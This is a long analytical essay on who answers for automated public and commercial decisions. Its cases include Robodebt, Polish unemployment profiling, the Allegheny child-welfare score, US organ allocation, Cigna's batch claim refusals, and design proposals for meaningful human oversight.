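Institutions often ask for a signature rather than written reasons, and for a time there seemed to be good evidence that even the signature's position on a form mattered. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. In the best-known part of the paper, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top reported driving further, which could raise their premiums.

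In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which reported five failed conceptual replications of the result, with 4,559 people in total, and a failed direct replication with 1,235. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

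Some commitments do work. Zickfeld and colleagues later tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*). Participants played a game in which they could keep more money by underreporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased honest payment, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The other 11 had no significant benefit. Neither experts nor members of the public correctly predicted which oaths would work best, so an office that writes its own oath has little reason to be confident that it will work.

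Even a successful oath addresses a different problem from the housing officer's. Taxpayers in the game knew their income and were tempted to lie about it. An oath might discourage the officer from favouring a cousin or claiming to have read files she only skimmed, but it wouldn't help her see who is missing from her list.

A signature that nobody follows up mostly records whom to blame. A doctor can sign a batch of insurance refusals without reading them or knowing why the insurer refused. If she expected someone to pick one refusal at random and ask her to explain it, she would have a reason to read them all.

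### Putting a manager's name to a system

British banking is a large test of naming people in advance. After the financial crisis, regulators often couldn't establish which executive had been responsible for what. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager responsible for it if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

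Public acknowledgement is mostly a form of process accountability. It makes it hard for managers to say that a problem was somebody else's responsibility, but it doesn't make them liable for everything that goes wrong. It therefore avoids the main objection to the "blank check" that military commanders might sign.

In one case, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform in 2018, and many of them then couldn't use their accounts properly. In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier adequately, including by checking that the supplier was ready. He had to test the assurances he received but didn't have to understand every line of code, and the same standard would suit a housing director who buys a filter.

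There is less evidence that the regime changed conduct in general. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The regime also started for all banks at once, so there is no similar group of banks without it to compare them with, and other rules were changing at the same time. Fines against individuals under the regime have been rare, which could mean that managers became more careful or that regulators find these cases hard to prove.

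### Registers and letters

The British government also publishes records of the algorithms its departments use. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments since 2024, covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A record names the organisation, the team and a senior responsible owner. It also describes what information the tool gives the human decision-maker, how humans review the results, and how people can appeal.

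These are sensible things to record, particularly for option-presenting systems, because the requirement covers tools that don't make the decision themselves. But departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that there were only 33 records that January. The requirement doesn't extend to local councils, which allocate most social housing in Britain. Each record describes a tool in general, so someone who looks up a housing filter could learn that it ranks people by medical need, but not that it recorded her household as two people.

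Two provisions of the EU's AI Act deal more directly with individual decisions. Under Article 26(11), organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

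The duty to inform could be weak, because a line on the application form saying that the office uses AI might satisfy it. The right to an explanation is stronger, but the person has to know enough to ask for one. Neither provision requires the organisation to name the person who decided, or the manager who set the length of a list. Compliance can't be assessed yet because the high-risk duties don't yet apply to housing software.

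The office could send the family of five either of two letters. The first says that their application was unsuccessful and names the officer who approved the allocation. This is a minimal form of public acknowledgement, and it directs the family's anger at someone who never saw their file. The second says that software removed their application before anyone read it because the office had recorded a household of two with low medical need. It names the director as the person who answers for the software and asks the family to tell her within a week, before the office lets the flat, if any of this is wrong.

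The second letter gives the family what they need to correct the mistake, and it costs little to send because software can fill in the reasons. Answering the replies costs more, so an office should invite them only if it can afford to answer them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an invitation to ask questions can be meaningless. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to compare the income welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two differed, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

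For example, a casual worker might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have earned that much while claiming. The government asked recipients to confirm or correct their income, but they had to find payslips that could be years old. If they didn't reply, the government used the average.

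Some people challenged these debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove someone owed money. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. A lawyer in the responsible department had already warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

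The government didn't stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it also conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June 2020. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, though he couldn't punish those who had left. The government agreed in September 2025 to pay victims a further A$475 million.

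Late acknowledgement cancelled debts, returned money and established who had ignored which warnings, but it couldn't undo years of fear or bring back the people whose families told the commission that Robodebt had contributed to their suicides. If the government had publicly accepted Carney's first rulings, it could have ended the scheme more than two years earlier. Officials had reason to expect questions only from individual recipients, whose cases they could settle one at a time without admitting that the method was wrong.

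A scandal might make other officials more careful. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches stereotypes about a group. In an experiment with 904 people, they did, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against people who claimed childcare benefits, and did not find this pattern. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, but they may already have differed from the earlier participants, and the researchers had no comparable group from before the scandal.

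## What happened when officials signed off automated allocations?

Robodebt often sent people debts that no official had checked. In four other schemes, a person had to act on the computer's output before it affected anyone. These schemes covered help for the unemployed in Poland, child welfare investigations in Pennsylvania, donor organs across the United States, and a large American insurer's payment of medical bills.

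Unlike the housing officer, who had an unranked list, these people all saw a category, a score, a ranking or a batch of proposed refusals. They therefore had a specific result to override, and their employers could count how often they did so.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, an article by the monitoring group AlgorithmWatch, which tracks automated decisions, the first profile was for people likely to find work quickly. The second gave access to most of the training and subsidies. The third, which contained about 30% of the unemployed, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them very little.

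A clerk interviewed each person at a computer and recorded the answers by choosing from lists. For example, the list for the main obstacle to finding a job had 22 options. The software combined the answers with facts such as age, gender and disability, added up the points and displayed a profile. The clerk could accept the profile or change it, but had to give a reason only for changing it.

Early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1% of profiles. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, sociologists who studied the scheme, later put the figure below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main reasons were that clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

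Researchers often explain this kind of deference by the way people think. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same job centres, finds that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology also influenced how clerks oversaw the system. This seems right for Poland, because training a clerk to be more sceptical would not have given her more time or a more tolerant supervisor.

The low figure also leaves out some disagreement. Clerks sometimes adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted from the software, and the records would then show that they had agreed with it.

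Even a clerk who checked every profile met people one at a time, so he could notice that a profile didn't suit someone but not that the ministry had decided in advance how many people would get each one. Internal documents show that officials adjusted the profiling formula to divide the unemployed in fixed proportions, at first 20%, 60% and 20%. They later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, expecting this to move more than a tenth of unemployed people into a different profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that officials hid a change in people's social rights by presenting profiling as technical and scientific progress.

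Other institutions, rather than the clerks, eventually challenged the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), then ruled against the scheme because parliament, not the government, should have specified what data it used. It also criticised the lack of legal rules for requesting a different profile. The government abolished profiling in 2019. But the ruling was mainly about which body should have made the rules, so it did not establish who should answer to a person the formula had wrongly put in the third profile.

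### Risk scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records about a family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how staff used these scores. If the software predicted a high enough risk that the county would later remove a child from the home, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", but staff could still decide against it with a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

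The tool did influence which families staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of the cases in the study both before and after the county introduced it, but the chance of an investigation rose from 58% to 71% for cases that the tool would label mandatory.

The county later discovered that a fault had made some of the scores wrong, mostly because the software had read zeros where the records contained other values. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore recalculate the correct score for each case and check whether staff had followed the wrong one.

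Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers' visits suggest that these were good choices, because the county then offered services to more than half of the investigated families in this range whose scores were too low, and to 15% of the others.

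De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who had always worked with a score, might not do as well.

The results are encouraging, but they don't show that staff could detect every kind of error. In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have calculated with the right data, so a correctly calculated score counts as correct even if it is a poor assessment of the family. Staff were also much less successful with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. These errors could send an investigator to a family for no good reason.

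How closely staff consider a score may also depend on its value. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but considered extreme ones. An error that moves a family's score from 9 to 11 may therefore matter less than one that moves it from 15 to 20.

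The county made the fault public, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as uncommon. Their data end in December 2017, and the county replaced that version of the tool about a year later. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool, which the county was still using, discriminated against families with disabilities.

### Organs offered out of order

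When an American donor dies, software ranks compatible patients by medical urgency, distance and other factors in a list called a match run. The staff of a regional organ procurement organisation are supposed to offer each organ in that order. A surgeon may decline an offer on behalf of her patient, and the staff then offer the organ to the next patient on the list. The staff can also bypass patients without offering them the organ.

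The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) is the national body that writes the matching rules. It defines "allocation out of sequence" as offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the ranking and is inconsistent with OPTN policies.

According to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review, procurement organisations skipped patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier. Each of these overrides took an opportunity away from someone who was entitled to it under the rules, so the increase is not evidence of better oversight.

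Some departures are easy to defend. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, and if hospital after hospital declines it, staff may have to choose between skipping ahead and wasting it. Federal regulations let a hospital transplant an organ into any medically suitable patient if it would otherwise go unused. But a New York Times investigation attributed the increase partly to favouritism and convenience, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review.

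The recorded reasons don't show which explanation is right. When staff bypass a patient, they enter a code for a reason such as the donor's medical condition, an attempt to place the organ quickly, or operational problems. The code for quick placement could describe a last effort to save a failing kidney, or a habit of calling a hospital that usually accepts. To tell these apart, a reviewer would need to know how long the organ had been outside the body, whom the staff had already called and whether a patient higher on the list could still have received it.

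In February 2025 the US health secretary ordered the network to deal with the problem. The OPTN (2025) replied in March with a plan to improve its policies and definitions and to make its members comply. In May the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), the federal agency that supervises the network, was still trying to establish what counted as a departure, and ordered the network to write a definition that analysts could apply to the data. Without one, procurement organisations could report different rates only because they counted differently.

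At the end of May, HRSA (2025) told the network to prioritize educating its members about the existing rules. It said early data suggested that members had been following the rules more closely since February. The attention may well have improved compliance, but staff who know that certain codes lead to a review also have a reason to use other codes.

The federal government launched a public dashboard of departures in August 2025. By September, the agency had also set up a group to help change the policies, according to HRSA's *September 2025 Update* (2025). The group updated the network's board in April 2026 (HRSA, 2026). Federal officials have therefore mostly asked the procurement organisations and the network to answer for the problem, and patients may never find out that they were skipped.

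### Insurance refusals signed in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, decided whether to pay for some routine tests and treatments. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a procedure with the code for the patient's illness. If the illness is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure, the company pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor as a proposed refusal.

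Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' records. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In principle, a doctor could have held back a claim and read the patient's record, but she could hardly have done this often at that speed.

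One patient, himself a doctor, received a bill of about $350 for a vitamin D test. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually decided that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not artificial intelligence, and that it helps the company pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. That point is fair for the treatment under review, but patients may have to pay the bill, and someone who has paid one may avoid the next test.

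Cigna's description of PxDx also weakens its own case, because the doctor adds only a signature if matching two codes is enough to decide a claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short for medical judgement if the claim needs it. Cigna could defend using a fixed rule for cheap, routine tests, but it would then have to tell patients that it had refused their claims under that rule, and they could ask whether the rule was a good one.

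Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and one issue was whether a doctor who approves a computer's refusal has made that decision. At that stage of a case, a court generally assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

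State lawmakers have also responded to insurers' use of software. Under a California law in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a qualified clinician may make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement. These laws are harder to satisfy with just a signature than a rule that only requires a doctor to approve every refusal. But neither sets a minimum time for the review, so enforcement will probably depend on records of what the clinician opened and read.

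### Does a human signature make a bad system look safe?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring a human to approve a computer's decisions can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

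Green objects that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do what these policies require, and most of the research he reviews suggests that they can't. People often accept a computer's bad advice and reject its good advice. Police officers in London, for example, believed matches from a face recognition system three times as often as the matches were right. When American judges departed from the advice of risk assessment software, they frequently did so to detain people it had recommended for release.

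Green therefore argues that requiring a human reassures the public without making the system much safer. It also gives the leaders who chose the system someone to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed sloppy detectives, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the blame would shift like this even if overseers were good at catching errors. If officials don't trust an algorithm unless people frequently override it, he says, they should improve it or stop using it.

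The insurance case fits this argument best. The doctors' signatures let Cigna present the result of a code comparison as a doctor's decision, though the doctors had almost no time to find mistakes. The Polish scheme fits it partly. The ministry described the profiles as advice, although clerks hardly ever departed from them, but this didn't reassure critics. Poland's data protection authority and campaigners objected before the scheme started, and they and others kept objecting until the government abolished it.

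The Allegheny County study is evidence against the claim that people can't catch a computer's errors. Green mentions it briefly and weighs it against other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. This is reasonable if his claim is only about what usually happens, as the hotline staff worked under good conditions. They had separate access to the facts and experience of deciding without a score. Still, the study shows that it is too strong to say people can't oversee algorithms, and that an institution can influence whether they succeed.

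The county also defended its tool the way Green describes, saying it would have few if any unintended harmful effects because staff were willing to use their discretion. The study gives some support to this claim. It doesn't justify the county's choice of what to predict or which records to use, and hotline staff had no control over either.

The organ network case supports Green's point that people often override a computer for bad reasons. But it doesn't fit his view that human oversight provides cover for a bad algorithm, because here the ranking applied the official rules and the people were breaking them. Replacing the algorithm would be the right response only if working down the list were so slow that it wasted organs. In that case, a problem with the list would have caused the overrides.

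These cases give less support to the claim that blame falls on frontline staff. Journalists, courts and regulators mostly questioned the Polish government, Allegheny County, the procurement organisations and Cigna. The clerks and doctors do not seem to have become moral crumple zones. This may be because all four cases became known through studies or investigations of a whole system. When the public hears about a single mistake, as in Detroit, it is much easier to blame the person who handled that case.

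### What override rates and review times can prove

Green cites European and British guidance suggesting that if people agree with a system too often, their decisions should count as fully automated. But an override rate counts both the errors that people catch and the sound results that they reject.

Suppose a share $e$ of a system's outputs is wrong. The overseer rejects a share $h$ of the wrong outputs and a share $f$ of the right ones. Her override rate $r$ is then

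$$r = e\,h + (1-e)\,f$$

Someone who knows only $r$ can't work out $h$ or $f$. The table shows three overseers who each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| How the overseer works | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects cases at random | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Rejects only sound outputs | 0 | 100 | 10% |

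An employer who demands an override rate of 10% would be satisfied with all three.

A low rate of changes is more informative if someone has separately measured how often the system is wrong, because staff can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they change. If 10% of the Polish profiles had been wrong and clerks had changed only 1%, they would have corrected at most one error in ten, but if only 1% had been wrong, they could have caught every mistake. Clerks may also correct more errors than the recorded changes suggest if they can fix a profile by altering the answers they type in, since the statistics don't count this as a change.

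The Allegheny study is more persuasive than an override rate alone because De-Arteaga and colleagues knew which labels were mistaken. Staff rejected 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. If a fifth of the labels had been mistaken, staff would have rejected about 32% of the correct ones. That difference is evidence that staff could tell mistaken labels from correct ones, though not reliably. Rejecting a correct label wasn't necessarily an error, since staff had to consider more than the risk the software predicted.

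Review times also provide an upper limit. Cigna's 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each add up to 100 hours of work. If it takes at least 30 seconds to open a patient's record and read the relevant part, the doctors could have read no more than 4% of the records, because

$$\text{share of records read} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average time per claim}}{\text{shortest time needed to read a record}} = \frac{1.2}{30} = 0.04$$

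The average would also be 1.2 seconds if the doctors spent two minutes on one claim in every 100 and no time on the rest, so it doesn't prove that they read none. Splitting their time that way might even be sensible if they could identify the one claim that needed attention, but they would have had to do so from the codes alone.

A very short review time can show that a review was inadequate, but a long one is much weaker evidence that it was adequate. The overseer may have left the file open while answering the telephone, or read every page without having the fact that would reveal a mistake. A Polish clerk could have spent an hour on each interview without discovering that the ministry had fixed the proportions in advance.

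An override rate would be meaningless for the housing officer, because she overrides nothing whichever of the four households she picks. Her review time would show only whether she could have read their files.

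## Which designs keep a named person answerable?

The housing officer can explain her choice among four files, but her work wouldn't show whether anyone checked the other 196. An office that wants someone to answer for those has to change how the list is made, what the officer sees, and what she can do about a mistake. Nearly all of these changes take staff time, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

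### A ranking that 23 people helped to build

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and canteens to places such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers decide who gets each donation, and each handles more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, so a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

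In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe the year they spent helping donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff design an algorithm for deciding where donated food goes. Staff of the recipient organisations represented the people who eat the food, who did not take part themselves.

Each participant answered at least 40 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in up to eight respects, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared the two models. Ten preferred the model based on their answers, and five preferred their own rules. One employee's rules favoured poor areas, while her answers put more weight on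 travel time, so the rule people seem to want depends partly on how they are asked.

For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule, a voting method, combines the rankings. With $m$ organisations, a model gives $m-k$ points to the one it ranks in position $k$. Participants thought that some groups should count for more, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. If each group had a single ranking, with $w_g$ votes for group $g$ and $k_g(x)$ for the position it gives organisation $x$, the score would be

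$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_g w_g\,\big(m - k_g(x)\big)$$

Here is an invented example with four organisations:

| Group | Votes | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C, D |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C, B, D, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | D, B, C, A |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A, D |

B gets two points from every vote, for a total of 200. C gets 170, A gets 149 and D gets 81. B wins although no group ranked it first.

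The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations in order, with each one's score, its average rank in each group and the features that stand out. Lee and colleagues call these recommendations, although the final choice is left to the dispatcher. Nearly all participants liked leaving that choice to a person. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know which site loves peaches and bakes pies with them. But the twelve were only about 3% of the 380 eligible organisations in the database, and they often included no group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

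To evaluate the algorithm, the researchers ran it on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what dispatchers had actually done:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of inequality (0 is equal, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
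| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These are large improvements, but the simulation compared an algorithm choosing alone with dispatchers choosing alone, so it didn't test what dispatchers would do with the list. A dispatcher in a hurry might pick whichever of the twelve always answers the phone, and some of the improvement in equality would disappear.

The finding about responsibility also covers only participants' reports that they felt responsible while answering the questions and assigning scores. Nobody measured whether dispatchers felt responsible for their picks, or whether a food pantry that missed out could get an explanation.

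The organisation's present software works somewhat differently. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, an account by the non-profit that runs the platform, a tool removes sites that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. The account credits Lee's research but doesn't mention a vote by stakeholders' models. In *People Over Algorithms*, written for the same organisation, Ridge says people should stay at the centre of these decisions. That is a sensible aim, but the organisation hasn't published figures on how often dispatchers depart from the ranking or how the distribution has changed.

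### The applicants who are not on the list

The housing office can publish the rule that forms its lists before any flat becomes vacant. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) goes further with a method for dividing a budget among projects. A committee first agrees on a small set of goals. An algorithm then divides the money, and each participant gets a receipt showing how it spent her share of a virtual budget.

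A housing office might record a family of five as a household of two. The applicant's receipt would show 30 points for medical need, 12 for waiting time and none for overcrowding, with the recorded household size as the reason. It would also show the lowest total on the list, 61. The family could spot the mistake from this receipt or from a letter explaining the exclusion, but not from the published rule alone.

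Publishing the rule may also help people cheat. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely in their system, because each participant's model affects many unpredictable decisions, and only indirectly. That argument applies to the people who design the rule but not to housing applicants, who could gain by exaggerating an illness once they know how many points it earns. The office would therefore have to check more of what applicants report.

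The officer's screen could also show how many applicants the software excluded and why. For the vacant flat, it might show that 61 households were the wrong size, 12 had incomplete files and 123 scored too low. She could phone the 12 households with incomplete files. If about 20 households were usually the wrong size, she would also have reason to ask what had changed. Food Rescue Hero lets each organisation decide whether the tool suggests sites with missing data. In a housing office, the same setting could exclude households without anyone judging their need, so somebody should have to justify it.

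However, explanations can falsely reassure people. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation. It seems better to display facts that someone can check, such as the recorded household size, than a general justification.

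Access to the excluded files lets the officer act on her doubts. Food Rescue Hero's dispatchers have a separate searchable map of all sites, so the ranked list isn't their only source. Such freedom lowered accuracy in the photograph experiments, but those had a known failure rate, which a housing list lacks. Favouritism is a bigger concern, since transplant staff who could depart from their ranking sometimes seem to have done so for convenience. The office could allow any search but record it. A "none of these" button would also need a defined consequence, such as a longer list within a day. Otherwise, officers would soon learn that pressing it only leaves a flat empty.

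Someone could also read a sample of the excluded files. In the earlier example, about 59 of the filter's 58,800 exclusions a year were mistakes. Reading 50 random files a month, or 600 a year, would uncover 0.6 of these mistakes a year on average. A random sample can show that a filter is very bad, but it protects hardly any individual family. The EDPS recommends more scrutiny where the risk is higher. Suppose 2,000 of the excluded files list a household size that doesn't match the number of names, and these contain 40 of the 59 mistakes. Reading 600 of them would uncover about 12.

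### Judging before looking

An overseer who has already formed an opinion may be harder to steer. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the laboratory of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, compares five ways to divide the work:

- The system suggests an answer, and the human accepts or changes it.
- The system alerts the human only when it detects a possible risk.
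- The human reaches a provisional decision, and the system then adds information.
- Another algorithm decides whether the human or the system handles the case.
- The human and the system decide separately, and a third party settles any disagreement.

Barot prefers arrangements in which the human judges the case independently, either before the system adds information or separately from it. When a suggestion comes first, people tend to stay close to it. Alerts work only if the system detects every dangerous case, and an algorithm that assigns cases is another automated system that somebody has to oversee.

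Barot's evidence for judging first is indirect. In one experiment, the quality of the advice doctors received affected their diagnoses, whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a person. Barot suggests that they may have followed it simply because they had not yet formed a view. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare doctors who judged first with doctors who didn't.

People who judge first may also find it hard to give up their answer, or may look at the system's output only to confirm it. Barot therefore thinks the method works best when their opinion is not yet firm. Judging first also takes longer, and the EDPS suggests it only for tasks that are not urgent.

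A radiologist can examine a scan before seeing the software's findings, but the housing officer can't read 200 files before seeing the list of four. She could instead first write down what should count most for this flat. If she wrote "more than ten years' waiting", the software could show her that nobody on the list met this condition and that one excluded applicant did, namely applicant I, who has waited 14 years.

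### A machine that asks questions

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second program that questions the overseer's provisional decision instead of suggesting one. It would draw its questions from the weakest evidence for that decision, the strongest evidence for an alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the result. A doctor using it would have to defend accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting one.

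Their example is a 40-year-old man with long-term back pain. A prediction tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, which didn't relieve the pain. A physiotherapist there suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and the man had no symptoms three months after an operation.

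From the start, the patient's pain had spread to both legs when he walked and eased when he rested, and he had tended to lean forward. A reflection machine might have asked the surgeon what else could explain those signs, or whether a scan would change the plan. It would raise the option she was about to dismiss, whereas Miller's evaluative AI leaves the doctor to choose which options to examine.

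One case in which a question would have helped is weak evidence, particularly since Haselager and colleagues chose it for that reason. Questions could also lead surgeons to abandon good decisions and result in unnecessary scans. Haselager and colleagues present the machine as a proposal and say that researchers should measure both kinds of error, the time the machine takes, and how doctors experience it. They also acknowledge that its designers become new participants in the decision. If the machine never asks about stenosis, those designers may share responsibility for the missed diagnosis, and a complicated machine could create a new responsibility gap.

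In the housing office, the strongest alternative would have to be chosen from all 200 files. A program that only required the officer to explain why she preferred B to C would make her defend her choice more carefully, but it would not challenge the list.

### Reasons for saying yes

The EDPS mentions asking operators for an explanation when they reject an output. This would create the same imbalance as in the Polish job centres, where clerks had to justify a result only when they changed it. If a rejection takes four extra minutes and an acceptance takes none, a busy officer has a reason to accept.

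Requiring a reason either way removes that incentive and may also improve the decision, as it did for Tao and colleagues' students. But officers who write hundreds of reasons will probably start to reuse phrases, so someone should read a few reasons at random and ask the officers about them.

An unranked list contains no recommendation for the officer to agree with or override, so she should record separately why she chose household B over the other three and why she accepted the list at all. She might have accepted it, for example, because the exclusion counts looked normal and she had phoned the applicants with incomplete files. The office should also keep a copy of the screen, because without it a reviewer six months later may be unable to reconstruct what she knew.

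### Approving, picking and contributing

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish a person who only approves a result from one who helps to produce it. They treat the software as an oracle machine, a program that can pause and query an outside source, which here is the person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The person may answer any question with an emergency stop, which ends the process without a result, but this option alone doesn't make a question real.

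| Set-up | Real questions | Route planner | Housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route | The officer approves or refuses one household |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks from several routes | The officer picks from four files |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The driver helps to decide where and when to travel, then refines the route | The officer questions exclusions, adds facts and gets new lists before picking |

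The number of questions alone can be misleading. Twenty yes-or-no questions that lead to a route are equivalent in theory to one choice from a list of $2^{20}$ (about a million) routes. A driver can answer 20 questions but can't read a million routes, so designers need to consider human limits as well as the formal structure.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more influence and shows them more of what the software is doing. This seems right for planning a journey, but an officer who could change the priorities for each flat might treat similar households differently or favour someone she knows. For allocations, it is probably better to let her correct facts and challenge exclusions but keep the published rule the same for everyone.

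Chiodo and colleagues also describe an unavoidable trade-off. A long exchange between human and machine makes the result easier to explain but harder to attribute to any one contribution. The difficulty of attribution is a serious problem for dividing blame or damages. It matters less for answerability, because a director with a good record of the exchange can explain who entered what, even if she can't calculate whose entry mattered most.

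The power to stop a system is of little use without enough time to act. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the human driver only 0.2 seconds before. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. Chiodo and colleagues report that the driver bore legal liability and Uber did not, despite faults in the software and in the company's safety culture.

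The person with doubts also needs the authority to act on them. In 2020 an algorithm set British school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

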